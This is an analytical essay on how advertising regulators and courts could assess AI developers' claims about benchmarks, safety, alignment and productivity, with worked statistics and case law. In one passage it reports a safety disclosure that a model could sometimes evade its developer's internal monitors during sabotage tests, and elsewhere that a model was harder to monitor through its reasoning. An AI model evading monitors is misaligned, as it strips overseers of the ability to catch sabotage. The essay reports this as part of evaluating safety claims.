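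| | Alert | No alert | Total clips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fall | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The caregiver would get about 100 false alerts for every real fall, and only about 1% of all alerts would be genuine. The system makes mistakes on a small share of the clips without falls, but there are so many of these clips that the mistakes swamp the real falls. If *p* is the share of clips that show a fall, the number of false alerts per real fall is:

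(1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

With these numbers, the system would produce 0.01 × 0.9999 ÷ 0.0001, or 99.99, false alerts per fall. Reducing that to one would require a specificity of about 99.99%. The one-in-10,000 rate is only an assumption, and a camera watching a healthy person would record far fewer falls, which would raise the number of false alerts per fall.

"Accuracy" on its own can be even less informative. A camera that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of the clips in this example correctly but miss every fall.

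SafelyYou gave customers a more useful number, "Only one false alarm per sensor every two years," which NAD found supported. To meet that rate, a sensor that judged one clip a minute, or about 1.05 million clips in two years, could wrongly flag only about one in a million. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clips, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

Judging claims about AI safeguards would require similar arithmetic. Dangerous requests are presumably a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot, so a filter with high accuracy could still block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. A developer would need to report how many dangerous requests the filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

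### Why 143,000 falls were not proof

SafelyYou had far more evidence than the other companies in these cases. According to Kilpatrick, it gave NAD an analysis of more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 care communities over five years, as well as peer-reviewed publications, case studies, satisfaction surveys and economic modeling. NAD still found that the evidence did not support the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care".

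The studies showed that falls and other outcomes improved in places that used the system, but not that the AI caused the improvement. SafelyYou's own report said that "no causal attribution" could be drawn. Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that caregivers had used information from the system to change how they looked after residents, and the studies did not separate the effect of those changes from that of the AI.

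More data would have made a fluke less likely, but it would not have ruled out other explanations for the result. For example, a care home worried about falls might buy a fall detector and also hire more night staff. If every home in the sample did both, data on 143,000 falls would be no better than data on 1,000 at showing which change had helped. SafelyYou could have learned more by installing the system in some homes at random and comparing them with the rest.

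SafelyYou could fairly object that its system is supposed to work through caregivers, so it makes little sense to ask what the AI does without them. A care home wants to know whether buying the system will reduce falls, and it matters less to the home whether the software or the staff cause the reduction. But SafelyYou would still have to rule out that the reduction came from changes the homes would have made without its product.

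NAD accepted SafelyYou's narrower claim that its system was proven to reduce falls by 40%, and emergency room visits after falls by 80%, "in the senior living communities we serve". According to Kilpatrick, NAD accepted this claim because SafelyYou had limited it to communities using the product. Read that way, the claim describes what happened in a particular set of homes, and SafelyYou had data from those homes.

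NAD was right that the two claims need different evidence, but the wording it accepted may give readers the same impression as the broader claim. The narrower claim still contains the words "proven to reduce", and many readers would probably conclude that the system caused the 40% drop and would do the same for them.

SafelyYou could also keep its claim of "over 99% accuracy" at detecting falls, provided it disclosed that the figure came from a single study. That is a light requirement for a safety claim, but it could be a practical one for AI developers, who often have one good test and nothing to compare it with.

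With no competitor to attack SafelyYou's evidence, NAD's staff had to find the weaknesses themselves. Kilpatrick describes them working through the company's retrospective analyses, survey methods and economic model, and was impressed by the staff's rigor. This suggests that NAD can handle fairly technical evidence, at least when medical and consumer researchers already use the methods involved.

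### The British approach

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the country's advertising code, has given general advice on AI assistants. The advice is needed because many companies advertise such products. The data for the ASA's *AI as a Marketing Term Report* included about 2,100 ads from 225 advertisers for new types of product made possible by recent AI, such as chat assistants and image generators.

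The ASA's advice is in *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*. The code covers advertisements and not the products in them, so the ASA can judge only how an advertiser presents an AI assistant, not what the assistant does or fails to do. An advertiser whose chatbot gave terrible advice would not break the code if its ads were responsible and made no misleading claims about the chatbot.

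Advertisers need evidence for objective claims. The ASA gives the example of a diet assistant advertised as working out a meal's nutritional content from a photograph. If the company can't show that the results are accurate, the ad could be misleading, and it could also be irresponsible if people ate badly as a result.

The ASA may be more lenient than NAD about vague claims. It suggests it might treat some claims about "productivity" as obvious exaggeration or opinion, and compares them to a car insurance ad that said the product "really solves your problems". It might also treat Microsoft's use of "seamlessly" this way, though presumably not the company's percentages.

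The British code requires advertising to be responsible as well as truthful. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) warns against promoting a homework helper as a way to get an essay written, and against demeaning men or women in ads for dating advice. It recommends that companies avoid implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and strongly discourages claims that such a service is suitable in an emergency. It has already ruled against an AI product's ad for making unauthorized medical claims and discouraging essential treatment.

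This lets the ASA deal with some harmful ads without first settling how well the AI works. But the guidance is about consumer apps and has no advice on benchmark results, dangerous capabilities or whether a model stays within its developer's limits.

### The cases nobody has brought

As of early December 2026, NAD does not appear to have ruled on a claim about a frontier model's alignment or dangerous capabilities. Its cases involving three of the world's largest technology companies concerned a video, a release date and an office assistant. The safety claims it has judged were about falls and babies, where people broadly agree on what counts as a failure.

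Companies have also withdrawn many of the more interesting claims before NAD evaluated them. NAD treats these claims as if it had recommended withdrawing them, which protects customers from seeing them again, but other companies don't learn what evidence would have been good enough. Even when NAD has given its reasons, it normally publishes only a summary for free and keeps the full decision in a subscription archive.

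Frontier developers also don't appear to have brought challenges against one another. The closest case in BBB National Programs' list of 2025 decisions is probably Prenuvo's challenge against Ezra AI, which was about full-body MRI scans. The same list has 15 entries, including compliance checks, for disputes among AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. AI developers compete at least as publicly as phone companies do, but each may be reluctant to invite the same scrutiny of its own claims.

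## Which statements by AI developers count as advertising claims

A rival could challenge a developer's statement at NAD only if the statement is "national advertising". This category includes paid messages meant to persuade people of the value of a company as well as a product. That matters because much of what developers publish about safety promotes the developer as a whole rather than any one model.

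NAD reads this definition broadly. Several of the Copilot claims it reviewed were on Microsoft's online support pages, which most people would think of as instructions. In the National Advertising Division's *Microsoft Corporation Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the pages counted as advertising because they were part of a website where Microsoft sold Copilot licenses. NAD read the definition at least as broadly in a case about ACT, which runs a college entrance test and had written on its website that test centers may "occasionally" cancel. According to Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Suggests Expansive Definition Of Advertising* (2021), NAD counted the statement as advertising because it reasoned that ACT had posted it to get people to register for the test.

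On this reading, a benchmark table in a launch post is clearly advertising. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra compares the model's scores with those of Anthropic and Google models and gives its price, $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI would struggle to argue that the table's purpose is purely scientific. It also couldn't defend the table by saying that its customers are businesses, since NAD held in the Copilot case that businesses are owed accurate advertising too.

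Testimony to a legislature is the furthest from advertising. It isn't a paid message, its audience is lawmakers, and BBB National Programs excludes political and issue advertising from NAD's work. The rules also exclude wording that federal law requires, but that exclusion would not cover a safety document that only a state requires. If a developer quoted its own testimony on a sales page, the quotation would presumably become advertising.

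Statements made in interviews are harder to classify as advertising, because NAD requires that the advertiser control the content. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever" on television, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, but OpenAI doesn't control what a television network broadcasts. That hardly matters in this case, because OpenAI made almost the same claim on its own website.

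### Facts and puffery

As a rough test, a claim is factual rather than puffery if someone could measure the thing claimed and a sensible buyer would rely on it.

Anthropic's description of Claude Fable 5.2 as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" is probably puffery on its own, because the "bar" is undefined. If the same phrase appeared above a table of coding scores, most readers would take it to mean that the model scored highest.

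OpenAI's sales page for businesses calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Most intelligent" sounds like a boast, but NAD took Samsung's "smartest fridge" as a real comparison, so it might well do the same here. OpenAI might prefer NAD to treat the phrase as a boast, because the table in its own launch post shows Astra scoring 61.2 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra came first on many of the other tests in the table, so OpenAI could still defend the claim as a factual one, but it would have to explain why those tests matter more than the Intelligence Index.

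"Most aligned" is harder to pass off as puffery, because OpenAI attached a number to it, and a published percentage is a factual claim however good or bad the test is. OpenAI reports on its sales page that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1 (2.4% versus 9.5%) on an internal test of how safely models operate a computer. The table gives no result on this test for Google's model, although OpenAI's claim covers models worldwide.

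The claim "our safest model yet" compares a model only with the developer's earlier ones. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reported that OpenAI calls Astra its "most intelligent and safest model to date". A buyer deciding whether to give the model access to company email would surely rely on that claim. But "safest" covers several properties, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to trick into misbehaving than its predecessor, but also harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning.

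The FTC's Green Guides, which cover environmental marketing, tell companies not to make unqualified general claims of environmental benefit, because a reader could take such a claim in many ways and the company is very unlikely to have evidence for all of them. The same rule would work for "safe". A developer could still say that a model is safer, but it would have to say in what respect.

### Opinions and forecasts

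OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was plainly giving an opinion when he suggested that Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. According to Axios, he ended the same briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," which is less clearly an opinion. Fast Company Middle East wrote that OpenAI says the model marks AGI's arrival, although that is not the company's official position.

OpenAI also defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could collect evidence on whether a system meets that definition, even if they disagreed about what counts as "most". If OpenAI put Brockman's closing line at the top of a sales page, NAD could reasonably ask what evidence the company had for it.

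A forecast is different because nobody can prove it false when it is made. If an executive predicts superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by 2030, a judge can't wait until then to rule. For statements about the future, NAD uses an approach from an earlier case about T-Mobile's 5G network. Because consumers know that a company may not achieve what it hopes for, NAD asks what "particular expectations" the statement creates.

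A prediction about the future of civilization gives customers almost no expectations about a product. But suppose a developer tells customers its next model will handle a junior accountant's work by spring, and some sign two-year contracts as a result. Those customers would expect the developer to have some grounds for the prediction, such as early test results. The National Advertising Division (NAD) could ask to see those grounds without deciding whether the prediction will come true.

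### What a promise needs behind it

NAD's fullest treatment of a promise is its case on JBS, a meat producer and the world's second-largest food company. JBS advertised that it was "committing to be net zero by 2040", meaning that by then its operations would add no greenhouse gases on balance. The Institute for Agriculture & Trade Policy, a non-profit group, challenged the claim, and JBS replied that it was only describing an aspiration.

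The National Advertising Division (NAD)'s *JBS USA Holdings, Inc. Net Zero 2040* (2023) draws on two earlier cases that the advertisers had won. Georgia-Pacific, a paper company, had set a goal of planting two million trees by the end of 2021 and showed that it was already carrying out its plans. Chipotle had suggested that its buying could make farmers "more organic", and it was buying organic ingredients on a large scale. NAD expected more from JBS because JBS had named an outcome and a date, while Chipotle had promised only to move in a certain direction.

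JBS had hired a consultancy to help measure its emissions and set targets, funded university research and issued a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals. NAD accepted that this was a significant investment, but found that JBS was still learning how it might reach net zero. Readers, however, would have thought that it had a plan and was carrying it out.

The appeal panel agreed. It found that the advertising conveyed that JBS was already implementing a documented plan that "has been evaluated and found to have a reasonable ..." of success, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends JBS Discontinue 'Net Zero' Emissions by 2040* (2023). Kelley Drye's *NARB Agrees Advertiser Can't Support Aspirational Net Zero Claims* reports that the panel also doubted whether JBS had enough science to show that the goal was feasible. JBS disagreed but said it would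 comply.

In the same case, JBS also advertised that the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, had "recognized" its commitment. JBS had signed the initiative's commitment letter, the first step in the process, so the claim was literally true, and JBS said it had used the initiative's own wording. NAD still objected because readers would think the initiative had approved JBS's strategy. AI developers often mention that an outside organization tested a model before release. This could mislead readers in the same way if the organization did not also conclude that the model was safe.

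Courts may require less support for aspirational claims than NAD does. New York's attorney general sued JBS over the same pledge in February 2024, and a state court dismissed the case in January 2025. The judge pointed to the steps JBS had taken and held that words like "ambition" and "goal" are not specific promises, according to Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*. By then JBS had removed the word "committing" from its advertising. It later settled, paying $1.1 million toward a farming program and agreeing to call net zero a "goal" rather than a "pledge" or "commitment". Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York Attorney General Obtains $1.1 Million Settlement* interprets these modest terms as a sign that courts are uncertain what proof, if any, an aspirational claim needs.

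### Safety policies as promises

A published safety policy is the closest thing in AI to a net zero pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

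NAD might well treat such a policy as advertising. It counted JBS's publicly accessible corporate reports among the places where the net zero claims appeared, and developers use their policies in marketing. OpenAI's sales page for Astra, for example, cites the company's safety policy when it describes the model's protections against misuse.

If NAD had applied the JBS test to Anthropic's 2023 promise, Anthropic would probably have passed for the third of its safety levels, which mainly concerned help with chemical and biological weapons. It had defined the safeguards in detail, then built them and activated them in May 2025. The higher levels look more like JBS's exploratory stage. Anthropic (2026) explains that it deliberately left the safeguards for those levels largely undefined, and that the ones it had sketched "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action".

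Anthropic would have had an answer that JBS lacked, though. A meat company can't just decide to have no emissions, but an AI company that fails to build a safeguard can still pause development. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause, and the doubt was about whether it would. A judge could look for evidence of that too, such as who had the authority to order a pause and whether the company could afford one. But no document written in 2023 could have proved what Anthropic would do under pressure three years later.

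In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, described as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic also sets out what the whole industry should do, but writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. The blogger TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

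NAD could have done very little about this. It can recommend that a company change or drop a claim, but Anthropic had already changed this one, and NAD can't make a company keep a promise.

The new wording also resembles what New York accepted from JBS, whose website now calls net zero an "ambition", according to Food Dive. This is a weakness in applying advertising rules to promises. If a watchdog demands a plan behind every commitment, some companies will make one, but it is much easier to replace the word "commitment" with "goal". The public then gets a more accurate statement but a weaker promise. Some of Anthropic's policy is still specific enough to check, including its promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons misuse.

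### Where the First Amendment draws the line

The First Amendment binds the agencies that take NAD's referrals, though not NAD itself. Those agencies can act fairly freely against misleading commercial speech but have much less power over political or scientific speech.

The Supreme Court set out the main test for restrictions on commercial speech in *Central Hudson* (1980), after New York banned an electric utility from advertising to promote electricity use. The Court described commercial speech as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". To restrict such speech when it is neither misleading nor about something illegal, the government needs a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without restricting more speech than necessary. The Court struck down New York's ban because it restricted more speech than necessary.

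Few documents are "solely" economic. In *Bolger* (1983), a condom manufacturer wanted to mail pamphlets that discussed venereal disease and family planning as well as its products. The Court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a product, and the manufacturer had an economic motive for mailing them. It relied on the combination and said that no single feature would necessarily have been enough. A launch post has all three features. A system card refers to a product, and the developer presumably has an economic motive for publishing it, but it doesn't look much like an advertisement.

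*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) extended this idea. After Nike publicly responded to reports of bad conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes, Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued, alleging that some of its statements were false. A California appeals court held that a campaign about a company's image was part of a public debate and not product advertising. The state's supreme court reversed this decision four to three, according to FIRE's *NIKE, INC., et al. v. MARC KASKY*. Writing for the majority in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, Kennard (2002) told courts to look at the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike was a business addressing potential customers, and it was making factual statements about its own operations to sell shoes.

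A developer's published account of how it tests its models fits that description quite well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. FindLaw's *California's "Creeping Commercial Speech"* called the California test "extraordinarily broad" and a threat to companies' participation in public debates. That worry is reasonable for AI, because developers are often the best-informed participants in arguments about risk.

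The FTC has looked beyond conventional advertisements. When it investigated OpenAI in 2023, it demanded all the company's "advertisements or public statements" about what its products could do, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, and asked about harms that OpenAI had discussed in its GPT-4 system card. However, the FTC's demand did not establish that these documents were commercial speech.

### Research that also sells the product

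AI developers' staff publish many research papers. The leading case on whether a scientific article can be false advertising is *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013). ONY sold a lung treatment for premature babies. The companies behind a competing treatment promoted a journal article that favored theirs, and ONY sued them under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising.

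A federal appeals court ruled against ONY, and Lynch (2013), the judge who wrote the opinion, called the statements in a scientific article "protected scientific opinion". Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Second Circuit Holds Controverted Scientific Article Is Non-Actionable Opinion* lists the conditions for this protection: scientists must legitimately disagree about the subject, the authors must disclose their method, and the data must be genuine and accurately described. A company may then hand out excerpts as long as they do not mislead readers about the article's conclusions, according to FindLaw's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc* (2013).

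A research paper by a developer's staff would often meet these conditions, since researchers disagree about how to measure alignment. A system card might not, because developers run many of the tests in system cards on private sets of questions, so outsiders can't always tell what a model had to do to pass. The ruling may also have a narrower reach. *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act* (Tushnet, 2013) notes that some of the opinion's language suggests a limit to claims made to specialized audiences. Doctors read the article about premature babies, while the readers of a system card include customers and journalists.

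Developers have a good argument for exempting their safety reports from advertising rules. The reports contain findings that would not help sell a model. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. NAD would have no reason to object to that disclosure, but a developer that feared a challenge to the rest of the document might publish a shorter one. Other researchers and governments would then know less about the model.

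Developers' reports on their models can arguably count as advertising because they also help sell the product. In its coverage of the ONY case, the trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive* described publishing clinical data and promoting it to doctors as "the hallmark of professional marketing". OpenAI tells businesses on its sales page that giving AI access to their systems "requires confidence in how it will act", then cites its alignment results as a reason for that confidence. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers", a claim that people would recognize as advertising if it appeared on a billboard.

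The reply seems right about sentences like Anthropic's, but it doesn't justify treating a whole system card as an advertisement. NAD could leave alone any finding that a developer publishes with its method and data, and step in when the developer repeats the finding on a sales page or claims to beat its rivals without showing the comparison. The court treated excerpts in a similar way in the ONY case. Similarly, POM Wonderful got into trouble for what its advertisements said about its pomegranate studies, not for publishing them.

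## What evidence would support a claim about capability

Suppose a developer's sales page calls its model "the best at coding" and a rival challenges the claim. NAD would probably ask for evidence comparing the model with its competitors, as it did with SafelyYou's "industry-leading" fall detector. The developer would almost certainly send benchmark scores. If the page also called the model "expert-level", NAD would need to know how it compares with experts. If the page said the model "saves hours a week", NAD would need to know how long people take to do their work with and without it.

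### How developers get a benchmark score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains how benchmarks work using GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so they collected grade-school word problems. A model's score is the percentage of its final answers that exactly match the correct ones.

The developer still has to decide which instructions to give the model, which tools it can use, how long it may reason and how many tries it gets. These choices can change the result a lot. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, two outside comparisons contradicted each other on cost, because the cost of a task depends on things like the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the software around the model.

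The same problem affects comparisons over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. But the later tests also used stronger "scaffolding", the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Some of the improvement may have come from that software, so a developer couldn't credit all of it to the model.

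Developers know how to get good results from their own models, but they may know much less about a competitor's, and they have little reason to learn. A judge would therefore need a record of the whole test set-up, for both the advertiser's model and its rivals.

### Whether the test measures the skill

Even a benchmark score obtained without cheating doesn't support a claim about a capability if the benchmark measures something else. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

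More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that happened to be available. For example, some researchers reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score may not be evidence that a model can handle awkward ones.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so these percentages may not apply to developers' in-house tests, but the basic problem surely does. A model might be excellent at short programming puzzles and poor at changing one feature in a large, badly documented program without breaking another. A developer that had tested it only on puzzles would have evidence for a claim about puzzles, but not for one about programming in general.

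### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. A model can then score well by remembering answers it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen even when a developer tries to avoid it. Bean and colleagues think it has probably inflated GSM8K scores, because models did significantly worse when other researchers tested them on similar new questions.

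Developers can also fit their models to a benchmark without training on its questions. If they try many techniques and keep the ones that raise the score, they will gradually end up with techniques that suit that benchmark.

The best defense against test questions appearing in the training data is to use questions that the developer has never seen. But if outsiders can't see them either, the result is harder for them to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample and let an independent tester hold the rest. For an older public benchmark, NAD could ask the developer how it searched its training data for the questions, and whether the model does about as well on new ones.

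### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they liked best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

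Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best rating would raise a developer's published rating even if the versions were identical, because every rating depends partly on luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but other developers could easily repeat the experiment.

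The two identical models had margins of error of about 20 points in either direction. If those are 95% intervals, luck typically moves a rating by about 10 points (the standard error). By a rough calculation, the highest-rated of two identical models would score about 6 points above its true rating on average, the highest of ten about 15 points above and the highest of 27 about 20 points above. Meta's versions presumably differed, so choosing the best one may also have produced a real improvement.

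A developer may choose the best of 27 versions, as long as it retests that version on new questions or votes and advertises the second result. NAD should ask how many versions the developer tested and see all the scores. It should also check that customers get the version that earned the rating, which Chatbot Arena did not guarantee.

### Right once and right every time

Customers often care more about whether a model will do something every time than about whether it can do it at all. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, grouped the questions into sets of four closely related ones and gave them to 18 models.

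The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the related questions, their average score fell to about 86%. Some other models did far worse on the stricter measure, and the lowest reported score was about 19%.

Small error rates add up over repeated tries. If a model gets each try right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and 20 in a row about 54% of the time. A developer could truthfully advertise an agent as 97% accurate per step, but calling it "reliable" would mislead a customer who needed it to complete 20 steps without a mistake.

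Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong, so the best models' 86% score comes from an exam that concentrates on things models find difficult. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A rival therefore couldn't fairly use the result to advertise that a model fails at 14% of everyday office work.

Google also had an interest in how its own models scored. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no Google model came first, which makes it less likely that the company designed the exam to favor its own models.

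### Whether 74% is better than 71%

Even a good benchmark might not support a claim that a model is "the best". Suppose Model A answers 370 of 500 questions correctly on a coding benchmark (74%) and Model B answers 355 (71%).

These 500 questions are only a sample of the coding questions that someone could have asked, and with a different sample both scores would have been a bit different. If each model had answered its own random sample of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be:

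√(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

A's 3-point lead is about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from B being 2.5 points better to A being 8.5 points better, so the result does not support calling A the best. The developer would need about 1,700 questions for each model for the same lead to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

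Models usually answer the same questions, however, which allows a paired comparison. The questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. A judge can look only at the questions on which they disagreed. Here are two ways that the same scores could come about:

| | Models mostly miss the same questions | Models miss different questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 345 | 270 |
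| Only A right | 25 | 100 |
| Only B right | 10 | 85 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 45 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |
| A's lead, in questions | 15 | 15 |
| A's lead, in standard errors | 2.5 | 1.1 |

If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any question on which they disagreed, and the standard error of A's lead would be the square root of the number of disagreements. With 35 disagreements, A's 15-question lead is 15 ÷ √35, or about 2.5 standard errors. Equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 less than 2% of the time, so A's lead is probably real. With 185 disagreements, the same lead is only 15 ÷ √185, or about 1.1 standard errors, and pairing hardly helps.

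NAD would need each model's result on every question to tell these cases apart. A developer that copied a rival's score from a launch post would not have the rival's result on each question. The developer would also need to run the models several times if their answers varied, and to compare its model with every serious rival, since "best" is a claim about all of them.

Developers' marketing includes small leads over competitors. According to eWeek, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. If the samples were independent, a lead of that size would need about 2,700 tasks per model to be statistically significant. A paired comparison might need far fewer. Developers can't rely on benchmark makers to do the statistical analysis, because only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty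 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### "Expert-level"

A claim that an AI system performs at expert level requires a comparison with experts. A high score on difficult questions isn't enough, because experts also have to work out what a client wants, find the right files and notice when something has gone wrong.

AI models perform very differently on different kinds of work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which is strong evidence for a claim about solving such problems. But on the Remote Labor Index, where human judges compare each model's work with a paid professional's, even Fable 5's work was at least as good on only 15.8% of the projects.

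*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organization, tried six models on real tasks that its own staff do. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. One employer's standard doesn't define expert work everywhere, but the result shows why NAD shouldn't accept a high rank on a general index as proof that a model is "expert-level".

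Some developers might instead claim that a model can do tasks that take a person a whole day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes such estimates, called time horizons. They depend on how long people took to do the same tasks, but people differ a lot in speed, and some tasks had no successful human attempt. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true figure behind an estimate of eight hours could be three and a half hours or 18. The rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a developer would have better evidence that its models were improving quickly than that one of them could do a day's work.

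### "Saves hours a week"

Users' estimates of how much time a model saves them can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, in software projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

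This is a good reason to agree with NAD that Microsoft's survey of Copilot users did not measure productivity. It doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, the tools are now well out of date, and the programmers already knew their projects very well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 96 Google engineers, which found that AI cut the time for one complex task by about 21%, though again with a wide interval.

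METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to reduce working time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) also warned that the results were unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

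METR's late 2025 trial of programmers probably underestimated the benefits of AI, because the people and tasks missing from it were probably the ones AI helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. An AI developer that advertised an average saving could therefore mislead customers whose work differs from the trial's.

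METR's later survey of 349 technical workers produced much larger estimates. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR (2026) suggests that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but hasn't saved a week if the project didn't need a dashboard. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong participants in the first trial had been.

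Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI made coding more productive but that the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision.

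METR has since tried a study design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task, making a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This was a pilot on one task, but the design would suit a developer that wants to advertise an improvement over its previous product. The design can't show how many hours either model saves compared with using no AI.

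### What NAD could judge now

NAD could already judge a specific, measured claim. OpenAI says Astra completes OSWorld 2.0 tasks in about 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 40 minutes each instead of 75, and that these times come from simulations. NAD could ask for the records, check the arithmetic and confirm that the claim doesn't imply an office worker saves 35 minutes per task.

Existing advertising standards also cover several ways benchmark results mislead. Just as POM Wonderful could not rely only on its favorable studies, a developer could not report its best result and hide 26 worse ones. NAD could reject a claimed lead that might easily be due to chance, and it could ask for a randomized trial to support a claim about hours saved.

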